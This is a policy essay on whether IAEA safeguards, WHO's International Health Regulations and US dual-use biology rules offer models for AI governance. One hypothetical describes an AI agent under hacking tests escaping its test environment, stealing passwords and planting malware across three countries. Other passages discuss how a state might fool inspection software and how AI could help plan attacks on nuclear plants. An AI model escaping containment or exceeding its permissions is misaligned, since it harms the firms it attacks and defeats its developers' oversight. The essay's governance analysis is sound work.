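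## AI in the nuclear agency's own inspections and security rules

Governments took six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program to agree on the Additional Protocol, and any government can still refuse it. The IAEA's staff started using AI in inspections without asking any government to ratify anything, because safeguards agreements already oblige the agency to keep its methods up to date. This absorption of AI extends to the agency's work on protecting nuclear sites, since a thief or saboteur might use AI to plan an attack.

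### The technological-developments clause

Under paragraph 6 of the 1972 model agreement, the IAEA must "take full account of technological developments in the field of safeguards". Governments copied the wording into their own agreements. Article 6 of the IAEA's agreement with Iran, in force since 1974, has the same sentence and commits the agency to using instruments "to the extent that present or future technology permits". Although written in the era of film cameras, the wording therefore covers software that learns to recognise images, provided it serves the inspection. The same sentence requires the agency to seek "optimum cost-effectiveness", so saving money was part of the purpose.

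The clause lets the agency change its methods but does not widen the inspectors' rights. If a state has accepted a camera above a pond of spent fuel, the agency may change the software that analyzes the pictures. The agency has to settle the details with the state before putting a camera in another room, and it would need a new treaty to make the state report on its AI companies.

Negotiators could put a similar clause in an AI treaty, since nothing in it depends on uranium. But the nuclear clause has worked for fifty years partly because inspectors have kept checking the same thing, whether all the material is still there and in peaceful use, and better instruments helped them do it. The capabilities that worry governments about AI change from year to year, so inspectors of AI companies would also have to keep revising what they look for, and a clause about methods would not authorize that.

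### What inspectors use and what they plan

The agency has practical reasons to want help from AI. In its October 2025 report to the United Nations, the IAEA (2025) counted more than 3,000 field verification activities at more than 1,300 facilities. Its safeguards department describes a growing workload and a strained budget.

The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), a summary of the January 2025 workshop in Vienna, reports that AI has improved two tasks. One is sorting published information, where software picks out items that may bear on a country's nuclear work and helps analysts decide what to read first. The other is reviewing surveillance footage from nuclear plants, where cameras record for months and almost all of the pictures show nothing happening.

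Suppose the cameras at a plant take a million pictures between inspections, and 100 of them show someone moving fuel. Software that catches 98% of the movements and wrongly flags 1% of the other pictures would leave a reviewer about 10,100 pictures to check, about 1% of the total. It would also miss two movements, which no reviewer would see. Most fuel movements are legitimate and appear in the plant's records, so a random miss would usually be harmless. But a government that understood the software's weaknesses could try to make an illegal movement look like the ones the software misses. The agency therefore has to test its software against people trying to fool it, as well as on ordinary footage.

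The workshop also produced several ideas to explore. Models that process both images and text might detect unexpected movements or let an inspector search a large archive by typing a question. Software might predict camera failures. The department could build its own tests of how well AI analyses satellite images, and could train models on artificial data, presumably because real images of a diversion are scarce. For many of these tasks, participants preferred small, specialised programs to large general ones because the small ones are easier to understand and sometimes perform better.

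The strictest condition in the summary is that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". This goes further than the usual rule that a person must make the final decision, because the software may not even propose one. The participants were more flexible about explainability. They accepted that an AI system's answers cannot always be explained, and asked instead for rigorous checks of the system and its output. They expected language models to keep giving confident false answers, and suggested tools that show the documents behind each answer.

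Checking the software's output may not be enough to satisfy a government under suspicion. The states that attacked the state-level concept in 2012 already feared that the agency's judgements would be political, and a warning that no analyst could explain would strengthen their argument. It helps to have analysts draw the conclusions, since they have to defend them before the board. But if an analyst reads only the fifty articles that the software ranked highest, the software has still influenced the conclusion, even though it recommended nothing.

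Data security also restricts the choice of tools. The paragraph just before the technology clause in the model agreement limits access to a state's information to agency staff who need it for their work. A single language model trained on every country's declarations could break that rule by revealing one country's secrets to an analyst working on another. The agency keeps some of its information on a network with no outside connection, so that material cannot be sent to a commercial chatbot.

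A year after the workshop, the department had an AI programme but still lacked many of the tools. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) announces SGAi, an initiative to find uses for AI, deploy it and write rules for its responsible use. Most of the ideas from the workshop depend on a companion project to bring the department's scattered data onto one platform. The department also lists 17 capabilities for which it most needs outside help, including AI tools for analysis and AI training for its staff.

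The regular budget pays for inspections, while new tools depend heavily on voluntary contributions. The department has support programmes with the European Commission and 23 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, so rival powers are still willing to help pay for the same inspectorate. An AI inspectorate with similar finances would have to ask the leading AI states for the money to keep up with those states' own companies.

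The department has given less priority to how AI might help a government cheat. Its list of needs includes preparing for the effects of new technologies, but not among the top 17. The workshop participants thought AI might help produce nuclear material, including through enrichment, and that policymakers and industry would need to work together to prevent misuse.

Better software cannot restore access either. In June 2022, Iran ordered the removal of the cameras the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal, so there was no new footage from them for software to review.

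### Attacks on nuclear sites

Safeguards target governments that might divert their own nuclear material. Nuclear security means protecting material and plants from thieves, terrorists and saboteurs, and the IAEA has much less authority over it. In *Nuclear Security* (2024), a resolution of the IAEA's General Conference, member states assert that responsibility for security within a state "rests entirely with that State". The agency publishes voluntary guidance and sends experts when a government asks.

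In *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (2025), published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), Anita Nilsson examines whether existing law covers AI. Nilsson, who ran the agency's nuclear security office from 2002 to 2011, reviews the relevant conventions and two binding Security Council resolutions. The most important is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, adopted in 1979. Its rules on guarding material originally applied only to international transport. A 2005 amendment extended them to material and plants inside a country and added twelve general principles.

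Neither text mentions AI or any other specific threat. Nilsson thinks the principles cover AI anyway, and points to three of them. States must base protection on their own evaluation of the threat, so if AI makes attackers more capable, the evaluation has to account for that. They should use several layers of protection, which matters if AI helps someone defeat one of them. They should also have quality assurance, which she takes to include the AI systems a plant itself uses.

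The principles would apply, for instance, to a plant that uses face recognition at its gate. Nilsson is concerned that an intruder might get in with false biometric data, or that a hacker might alter the software so that it accepts the wrong person. The convention has no specific requirements for computer security, but she reads it as requiring governments whose plants rely on digital systems to protect those systems. She also worries that a hacker could change the software in control systems without anyone noticing. She is more doubtful that a robot or drone could fight its way past several checkpoints to a reactor's vital areas, and asks for detailed study of whether this is possible.

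Nilsson therefore doubts that governments should revise the conventions, especially since AI would keep advancing while they negotiated. The history of the 2005 amendment supports her. Governments began work on it in 1999, but it came into force only in 2016, and 28 of the convention's 165 parties had still not ratified it when she wrote. Governments can act much faster after a disaster, as when they adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl in 1986, but her argument does not depend on a disaster happening first.

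Still, a principle broad enough to include AI gives a plant manager little idea of what to do about it. A country that never tested its face-recognition gates against faked images could still claim to have followed the convention. The practical detail has to come from the IAEA's guidance, where Nilsson finds a gap. By April 2025 the agency had published 48 guidance documents on nuclear security, three of them on computer security, and none dealt specifically with AI. She recommends revising them to cover how to authenticate information and detect altered software, and adding AI to the reviews in which foreign experts visit a country. She also wants the agency to work more closely with the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which had already published eight joint standards relevant to AI. The agency can revise its guidance much more easily than governments can amend a convention,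 but governments don't have to follow the guidance.

Hackers have already attacked nuclear plants, according to Fuming Jiang, an IAEA director quoted by NDTV. Case Lackner and Zarka argue in *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies* that trying to stop every attack is unrealistic and that operators of highly digital plants should put reliability and resilience first.

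The IAEA has so far responded mostly with research and discussion. In September 2024 its members asked the staff to keep identifying the benefits and challenges of AI for nuclear security, and to explore whether they could offer technical help. The agency has since invited research organisations to join a project that will look for weaknesses in the computer security of AI in nuclear facilities and develop protective measures and training, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*. A side event at the agency's computer security conference in May 2026 dealt with the difficulties of regulating AI in the nuclear sector (VCDNP (2026)).

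As of late 2026, the agency does not appear to have published any security guidance devoted to AI. The best opportunity for new guidance is the revision of four of its most senior security documents, which was under way in 2025 according to the *Chair's report* (2025) of WNTI, the nuclear transport industry's association.

### The companies that make the models

AI developers and nuclear security specialists had little contact until recently. In July and October 2025, the VCDNP and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, held two online meetings for the two groups. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports the participants' conclusions.

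The experts worried most about the public record. Licence applications, environmental studies and court cases contain detail about nuclear plants that is too extensive and technical for most criminals to use. An AI model could combine it with satellite pictures, suggest what the blacked-out passages contain and identify the weakest plant. The experts expected AI to help most with choosing a target and planning the attack, and less with carrying it out, because an attacker would probably still have to get inside. Some pointed out that software could already sift large amounts of data before the latest models appeared, so it is uncertain how much the new models add.

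Case Lackner and Kara conclude that the nuclear side will have to do most of the work of reducing these risks. Plants differ too much, and keep too much secret, for AI companies to block every harmful use. Anyone can also remove the safeguards from a downloadable model. The Frontier Model Forum paid for the workshops, and this conclusion suits its members, but the point about downloadable models holds regardless of who paid. A plant's defenders have to assume that attackers have a model without safeguards, whatever the leading companies do with their own.

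Case Lackner and Kara propose regular, informal and off-the-record meetings between the two groups. That is a sensible start, but it falls far short of inspection. The IAEA has no right to see a company's safety tests or to ask it to delay a release, and neither the agency's use of AI nor its advice on guarding plants gives it that right.

Nuclear Engineering International's *Atomic Canyon inks AI deal with IAEA* describes a partnership that lets a Californian start-up use the agency's data to refine its models. This fits the agency's original task of promoting nuclear technology, but it makes the agency a supplier to an AI developer, with no supervisory role. If thieves used a chatbot to choose a poorly guarded plant, the agency could help the plant's government improve security at that government's request. Other authorities, most likely in the chatbot maker's own country, would decide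 whether the maker should have prevented it.

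## International health rules: from a list of diseases to all hazards

A government under nuclear safeguards knows in advance what it must declare, because everyone agrees on what uranium is. Health officials have a harder job, since the disease that matters most may be one nobody has seen before. The International Health Regulations handled that problem badly for decades. In 2005 governments rewrote them to cover threats that no one could list beforehand. That revision is especially relevant to AI, where regulators also have to prepare for dangers they cannot yet name.

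### Three diseases and a reason to hide them

The regulations grew out of nineteenth-century conferences on quarantine. WHO's first version, from 1951, covered cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, relapsing fever and typhus, according to *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective*. Governments dropped typhus and relapsing fever in 1969, when they renamed the rules the International Health Regulations, and dropped smallpox in 1981 after eradicating it. That left only cholera, plague and yellow fever on the list as HIV was spreading around the world.

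A government that found a first case of a listed disease had 24 hours to tell WHO, which published the news in a weekly bulletin. Other governments could then protect themselves, for example by asking travellers for vaccination certificates or disinfecting ships. The rules limited how strict these measures could be, because the aim was to stop disease with as little harm to trade as possible.

In practice, governments went beyond the maximum restrictions the rules allowed. After Peru reported cholera in 1991, several countries turned away its food exports. After India reported plague in 1994, airlines cancelled flights and some countries stopped importing Indian goods, although the outbreak was small. Other governments could see that reporting an outbreak could damage their trade and travel. David Heymann, who ran WHO's work on infectious diseases during the 2003 SARS outbreak, told the *ESWI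 pandemic preparedness summit* in 2022 that some countries had kept quiet to protect their economies. Others recorded cholera as ordinary diarrhoea.

WHO could do little when a government failed to report an outbreak, because under the 1969 rules it could use only information that governments supplied (Baker and Fidler, 2006, *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*). IAEA inspectors before 1991 were similarly limited, but they could at least measure what a government had declared.

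### Ten years to a new text

Specialists knew about the weakness well before a disaster exposed it. In 1995 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, asked WHO to revise the rules. WHO's first draft replaced the named diseases with syndromes, such as fever with bleeding, so that doctors could report an illness before they knew its cause. Trials in about twenty countries went badly, partly because officials could not match a broad syndrome to a fixed set of border measures, and the revision stalled.

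Meanwhile, WHO's staff did what they could without new rules, as the IAEA's staff had done in the first part of Programme 93+2. They searched news reports for signs of outbreaks and built a network of institutes that could send experts at short notice. Member states endorsed the use of unofficial reports in 2001, but governments still had no duty to report a new disease.

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal pneumonia, appeared in Guangdong, China, in November 2002. It was not on the list, so China broke no rule by not reporting it to WHO. On 10 February 2003, WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people in a week. WHO asked the government, which reported 305 cases and five deaths the next day. Beijing's hospitals kept hiding patients until April, when a retired army surgeon told journalists about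 them. WHO advised travellers to avoid affected cities, although the 1969 rules gave it no clear authority to do so. By July, doctors and health officials had stopped the outbreak by isolating patients, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths.

Governments finished the revision within two years of SARS, and the Assembly adopted it on 23 May 2005. In the eight years before the outbreak, the specialists' warning had led only to drafts. This weakens the hope that governments will regulate AI in response to a warning alone, though the early drafts did give negotiators something to work from.

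Under WHO's constitution, regulations that the Assembly adopts bind every member that does not object by a deadline, so the 2005 rules came into force for almost the whole world on 15 June 2007. The Additional Protocol, which governments join one by one, has spread far more slowly. An AI agency could use WHO's opt-out procedure, but its members would first have to ratify a founding treaty that allowed this, as WHO's members did in the 1940s.

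### How the 2005 rules work

The revised rules define disease as an illness or medical condition that could seriously harm people, "irrespective of origin or source". That covers illness caused by a new virus, a chemical leak, a radiation accident or a deliberate attack. *Global Public Health Security* lists biological terrorism among the reasons for the wider scope. Several governments did not want a health agency investigating weapons, so negotiators chose wording that covers an attack without mentioning one. *Global health security and the International Health Regulations* (Andrus, Aguilera and colleagues, 2010) also describes a shift from trying to stop disease at the border to trying to stop it where it starts.

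Each government must have an office, its "national focal point", that WHO can reach at any hour. When that office hears of a worrying event, officials use a decision tool in Annex 2 of the regulations, which asks four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

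If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. It must also report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from wild virus or a new type of human influenza, whatever the answers. National officials have 48 hours to assess an event and then 24 hours to report it.

The tool is meant to flag more events than turn out to be emergencies, because WHO can easily dismiss a false alarm, whereas a missed outbreak can do great harm. Before governments adopted it, British researchers tried a draft on the 30 events important enough to appear in the national surveillance bulletin for England and Wales in 2003. Baker and Fidler report that the draft would have required governments to notify WHO of 12 of them, including every event that the researchers thought might become an international emergency.

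The rules on evidence changed as much as the rules on scope. WHO may now act on reports from journalists, doctors, charities or other governments. It asks the country concerned to confirm them, and the country must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. If the country refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, WHO may share what it knows with other states. A government therefore gains less by staying silent than it did in 1969, since the news may come out anyway.

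WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of experts, even if the affected country objects. The Director-General can then issue recommendations on matters such as travel and screening, but governments do not have to follow them. If they impose stricter travel or trade measures, they must give WHO their reasons.

Governments also promised to build "core capacities", the laboratories, trained staff and lines of communication needed to detect and respond to outbreaks. They had until June 2012, with two possible extensions of two years each. The regulations set aside no WHO money for this and contain no penalties. A government that accuses another of breaking them can negotiate, ask the Director-General to mediate or, if both sides agree, go to arbitration.

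### The decision tool on two cases

WHO added practice scenarios to its guidance on Annex 2 after a consultation in 2008, according to PAHO, its regional office for the Americas. In a similar scenario, a hospital has nine patients with severe pneumonia, including two nurses who treated the others. Three patients have died, and tests for influenza and other common causes are negative. The national focal point learns of the cluster at 9 a.m. on Monday.

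The impact is serious, because people are dying and the disease appears to be infecting hospital staff. The event is unusual, because nobody can identify the cause. Those two answers are enough to require notification, whether or not the disease will cross a border or other countries will cancel flights. The officials must finish their assessment by nine on Wednesday and notify WHO by nine on Thursday at the latest. The 1969 rules would not have required them to report the disease, however many people died.

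Suppose a company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills. The agent gets out of its test environment, breaks into the computers of firms in three countries, steals passwords and leaves malicious software behind, but nobody falls ill.

The regulations' "all-hazards" approach covers only hazards to health. They define an "event" as a case of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease, and this incident is neither. The government therefore has no duty to tell WHO about it, and WHO has no authority to ask. The incident scores higher than the pneumonia only if the four questions are read loosely, ignoring that they concern public health. On that reading, its impact on the firms is serious, it is unexpected, it has already spread internationally, and governments might well restrict the company's products.

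The rules would apply if the story were slightly different. If the software altered the chemical dosing at a waterworks and put people at risk of poisoning, the government would have to assess the danger as it would any other contamination. It would also have to assess the danger if someone used an AI model to help make a virus and the virus escaped. In both cases, health officials would deal with the poisoned water or the infected patients but would have no authority under the regulations over the AI model. WHO can adapt to AI to that extent, but another authority would have to supervise the developer, as with nuclear plants.

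The form of the tool is still worth borrowing. Negotiators could replace "public health impact" with "harm", keep the rule that two yes answers are enough, and have a workable first draft of a duty to report AI incidents. They would not need to list dangerous capabilities in advance, which would soon be out of date. Finding out that an incident has happened would be harder. Sick people go to hospitals, where doctors, relatives and reporters notice them, and WHO relies on this when it uses unofficial reports. But only the company may know about an incident on its own computers, so rules for AI would need to protect employees who speak up, and perhaps require outside testers to report what they find.

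### The emergencies since 2009

By late November 2026, WHO had declared nine emergencies under the 2005 rules.

| Declared | Emergency | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | H1N1 "swine" influenza | The United States reported cases a week earlier |
| 5 May 2014 | Polio | An old disease that was crossing borders again |
| 8 August 2014 | Ebola in West Africa | Guinea reported it in March |
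| 1 February 2016 | Zika virus and birth defects | Brazil confirmed the virus in May 2015 |
| 17 July 2019 | Ebola in eastern Congo | Congo declared an outbreak in August 2018 |
| 30 January 2020 | COVID-19 | WHO learned of the Wuhan cases on 31 December 2019 |
| 23 July 2022 | Mpox | Britain reported a case in May |
| 14 August 2024 | Mpox, new strain | Scientists first detected the strain in September 2023 |
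| 17 May 2026 | Ebola in Congo and Uganda | About 246 suspected cases at the time |

None of these was cholera, plague or yellow fever, so the old list would not have required a report of any of them. The wider scope was clearly worth having, but WHO was sometimes slow to act. In West Africa, it waited more than four months after Guinea's report to declare an emergency, by which time there were about 1,700 cases. In 2015, an outside panel that WHO had asked to review its response, chaired by Barbara Stocking, criticised the delay. The panel also found that nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended.

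Countries were also late in building the core capacities. In November 2014, more than two years after the first deadline, 64 countries told WHO that they had the capacities, 81 asked for more time and 48 did not reply. The 64 had assessed themselves, so from 2016 WHO offered joint external evaluations, in which foreign experts and national officials score a country together. More than 100 countries had one within a few years. The evaluations gave WHO better evidence, but they are voluntary.

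The 2026 Ebola epidemic is a more recent test. *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DR Congo, Uganda a global health emergency* (Belge, 2026) reported 80 suspected deaths at the time of the declaration and confirmed cases in both capitals, Kampala and Kinshasa. The virus was the Bundibugyo strain, for which no approved vaccine existed. WHO declared the emergency at a much lower case count than in 2014 or 2019. But by 17 November, health officials had reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths across eight Congolese provinces, making it the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record (WHO, 2026).

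The deaths do not prove that the rules failed, because an emergency declaration cannot supply a vaccine or make a conflict zone safe for nurses. But the virus seems to have spread unnoticed for some time, since there were already a couple of hundred suspected cases and infections in two capitals. Baker and Fidler predicted in 2006 that weak local health services would limit the system more than national offices would. On 27 November WHO updated its recommendations and called for better security and faster research, and it has little power to do more.

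### COVID-19

COVID-19 tested almost every part of the 2005 revision at once. The use of unofficial reports worked. On 31 December 2019 WHO staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority, and an outbreak mailing list had carried the news the night before. On 1 January WHO asked China for information. China replied on 3 January, although the rules require a first response within 24 hours.

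China identified a new coronavirus on 7 January, according to WHO's *Preparing for large-scale community transmission of COVID-19* (2020), and scientists published its genome a few days later. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was passing between people until 20 January. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. The Director-General declared one on 30 January.

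In May 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark, former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former president of Liberia, concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before it did. The panel was more critical of what followed, calling February a lost month in which most governments waited to see whether the virus would reach them. An earlier declaration would therefore have gained only those eight days unless governments had also responded differently.

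The panel thought the regulations slowed WHO down. It wanted WHO to be able to publish news of an outbreak without a government's approval and to send experts into any country at short notice, similar to the access that inspectors have under the Additional Protocol. WHO's specialists did not begin their work in Wuhan on the virus's origins until January 2021, a year after the outbreak, and only after long negotiations with China.

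The panel also found that countries' preparedness scores had poorly predicted how well they coped. The United States, for example, had ranked near the top but had one of the highest death tolls. The scores measured laboratories and plans, but not whether leaders would act on what the laboratories found. An AI inspectorate that scored companies on their safety teams and written policies could make the same mistake.

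Other governments also continued to punish countries for reporting outbreaks. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days Britain, the United States and many others restricted travel from southern Africa. WHO had advised against such bans, but the countries that imposed them faced no penalty. In 2006 Baker and Fidler had warned that fear of losing trade and tourism could still discourage reporting under the new rules.

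### The 2024 amendments and the American exit

Member states had already amended the regulations in 2014 and 2022, and in 2022 they began work on the lessons of the pandemic. One proposal, from India, New Zealand and the United States, would have put a 48-hour limit on assessment directly into the article on notification, counted from when the national focal point received the information (WHO 2023). The amendments that governments eventually agreed left the notification duty largely unchanged.

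The World Health Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024 in a resolution entitled *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments*. They create a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert for an infectious disease that is spreading widely or likely to do so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems. WHO considered using the new level for Ebola in May 2026 and decided against it. The amendments also require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules, set up a financial mechanism to help poorer countries build their capacities, and establish a committee to encourage compliance. The committee cannot punish anyone, and WHO did not get the right of access that the independent panel had proposed.

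The amendments came into force for most countries on 19 September 2025. A few governments that had rejected an earlier change to the timetable had until 19 March 2026 to object (WHO (2024)). Others joined late, including Canada, where the amendments took effect in May 2026.

The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, shortly before its deadline. Its health and foreign secretaries argued that they would give WHO too much influence over American policy. This objection is legally weak, since WHO's recommendations are still only advice. The United States also says that its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), which is hostile to the organisation's plans. It is less clear whether the 2005 rules still bind the country. They allow non-members to take part, as Liechtenstein and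 the Holy See do, but they do not clearly cover members that leave.

The opt-out procedure makes joining automatic, but a government can still leave by sending a letter. The United States left even though it had helped to draft the 2005 rules, paid more to WHO than any other country and proposed some of the stricter reporting deadlines. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so an AI agency would face the same risk of a US withdrawal.

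### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Member states negotiated a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, to cover matters the regulations hardly touch, above all who gets vaccines. They adopted it on 20 May 2025 but postponed the hardest part, an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return receive some of the vaccines, drugs and tests that companies make from them.

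In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production. They would donate at least half of that and offer the rest at affordable prices. The annex has to define who counts as a participating manufacturer.

Countries have bargained over virus samples before. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories around the start of 2007 because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a scheme for pandemic influenza in which manufacturers that use the shared samples promise some of their products or other help. The grievance returned during COVID-19, when rich countries bought enough vaccine to cover their populations several times over while poorer ones waited.

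KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes the dispute. Richer countries want an open database that scientists anywhere can use immediately, and the drug industry points out that publishing the coronavirus genome in January 2020 helped companies make vaccines quickly. Many poorer countries want guarantees before they share. Some propose a closed database whose users must register and sign contracts with WHO. Both sides have a reasonable case, because open data sped up the vaccines but did not ensure that poorer countries received them.

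The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for poorer countries, reports that at the September round they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases should take part. Some delegates told the network that there was no reason to rush. The ninth round ended on 13 November without a text, though its French co-chair called the talks remarkably constructive (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*). The new target is the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

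Despite KBIA's headline, no country has signed the agreement, because it cannot open for signature until the annex is ready. Countries cannot ratify it until then either, as Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) explains. The agreement will need 60 ratifications to come into force. If governments meet the new target, they will finish the text more than seven years after the start of the pandemic.

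### Learning without compliance

Defenders of the health regime can argue that few international bodies have revised their rules so often. Governments replaced the list of diseases after SARS, WHO added external evaluations after the West African Ebola epidemic, and governments amended the regulations again after COVID-19. WHO has also kept working through a major epidemic and the departure of its largest funder.

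Critics reply that governments have mostly accepted changes that demanded little of them. Governments agreed to report more kinds of events and to let WHO use news reports, but they have never accepted penalties for hiding an outbreak or for punishing a country that reports one. The record supports the critics on this point. Many governments accepted short-notice nuclear inspections after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program, but they would not give health experts the same access after a pandemic that killed millions.

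Sanctions might not have helped much, though. A government that fears losing its tourists has more reason to stay silent if it also expects a fine for late reporting. The more promising remedy is to make reporting less damaging to the country that does it, through money for the response, a guaranteed share of vaccines or restraint by other countries on travel bans. The unfinished annex is an attempt at this, but negotiations have been slow because countries find it hard to agree on the terms.

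AI companies would face a similar choice. The first to report that its model had broken into someone else's computers would attract regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity, while a competitor that didn't report a similar incident would avoid them. Governments could easily copy the 24-hour deadline and the four questions, but they would also need to give companies a reason to report first, such as protection from some penalties for prompt and full reports.

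## United States oversight of dual-use biology research

American officials who oversee dual-use biology try to act when a scientist proposes an experiment, by asking what someone could do with the results. The International Health Regulations apply later, once a patient has fallen ill or a poison has leaked. The American officials' work is therefore more like testing AI models than anything nuclear inspectors or WHO do.

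Dual-use biology research is hard to oversee because governments cannot guard and count knowledge as they do plutonium. If a laboratory learns what would let an animal virus spread between people, both vaccine makers and someone who wants to start an epidemic can use the finding, and nobody can withdraw it after publication. Officials can only intervene before or during the experiment, or before the scientists publish.

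The United States regulates dangerous pathogens by law. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory that holds any of the listed germs or toxins must register and accept inspections, whoever funds it. The rules on dual-use knowledge have a much weaker legal basis, because they are mostly conditions on federal research funding.

### The Fink report and the bird flu papers

In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The same year, Australian scientists reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus much deadlier. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, then set up a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink to study whether biologists were unintentionally helping terrorists. In testimony to a Senate committee, Parker (2024) begins his history of American oversight with the Fink committee's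 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*.

The Fink committee named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review in advance, including any that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more contagious. It wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing, through the biosafety committees that universities already had for genetic engineering. It also asked for a national board of scientists and security experts. The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004, but the board could only give advice. In 2007 the board proposed a system of local review, but the government did not act on it for almost five years.

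Two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus ended the delay in federal oversight of dual-use research. H5N1 kills an estimated 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily between humans. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each submitted a paper on altered viruses that could pass between mammals through the air. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for both studies, and no federal policy had required a dual-use review first.

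In December 2011 the board advised *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Officials hoped to send the full papers to scientists with a good reason to see them, but they had no system for deciding who qualified. The researchers stopped their experiments in January 2012, and a WHO meeting in February favoured full publication. In March the board read revised versions and reversed its advice, although six of its 18 voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by June.

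Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that funded the work, argued that its benefits outweighed its risks because a pandemic was more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson disagrees in *The Fauci factor*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now. He writes that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments, and that such work has never predicted a pandemic. Wain-Hobson is a fierce critic of this research, but his first point explains why the government shifted its attention from publication to funding. By the time the board saw the papers, the viruses existed and editors and reviewers had read the methods.

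### Rules from 2012 to 2026

The government issued its first policy in March 2012, the same week the board changed its position. Five more sets of rules have followed.

| Rules | What triggers review | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 policy | Federally funded work with one of 15 listed agents, if it may have one of seven effects | The agency that pays | Safety conditions, advice on publication, loss of funds |
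| September 2014 policy for institutions | The same agents and effects, at institutions that take federal life-science money | A university committee, then the agency that pays | A written plan to reduce the risk |
| October 2014 pause | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious | NIH and other funders | No new funds, and a request to stop current work |
| December 2017 framework | Work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic | A health department panel advises and the funder decides | Funding, funding with conditions, or refusal |
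| May 2024 policy | A longer list of agents and effects, or any pathogen that the work might make capable of a pandemic | A university committee, then the agency, with a department panel for the riskiest work | A plan to reduce the risk, conditions, or refusal |
| July 2026 policy | Any agent, if the work could have one of seven effects and seriously harm society | The scientist, the university and a national panel, then the agency | A ban on federal money, or a redesigned experiment |

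*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) mostly required agencies to review their own grants. It was also meant to collect information for a better policy later. The 2014 policy moved the first step from agencies to researchers. A lead scientist had to refer relevant work to a university committee, which assessed it and drew up a plan with the agency. NIH gave institutions until September 2015 to comply. The policy also covered privately funded work with the listed agents if the university took federal life-science money.

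Accidents in the summer of 2014 led to the pause. Staff at a government laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox. Although unrelated to the bird flu research, these events weakened the claim that the best laboratories do not make mistakes. In October the White House stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" research on three kinds of virus. Biologists use that term for any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but officials use it only for the small part of such work that might make a pathogen more dangerous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the NIH institute responsible sent 18 letters about the pause to 14 institutions.

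The pause lasted until the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent, adopted its review framework in December 2017. The White House had asked every agency that funded such research to create a similar process, but the Congressional Research Service found that only the health department did. Its panel reviewed just three projects in the first five years, perhaps because little research was dangerous enough to need review, or because the funders referred too little of it. Outsiders could not tell which, since the funders decided what to refer.

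### Who decides what counts

COVID-19 turned this into a political dispute. Since 2014, NIH had supported a study of bat coronaviruses by the EcoHealth Alliance, an American charity. The study included experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH reportedly concluded that the project did not meet the criteria of the pause or the 2017 framework. Some critics thought that both should have applied. Defenders of NIH's decision replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the alterations had not given it a new ability.

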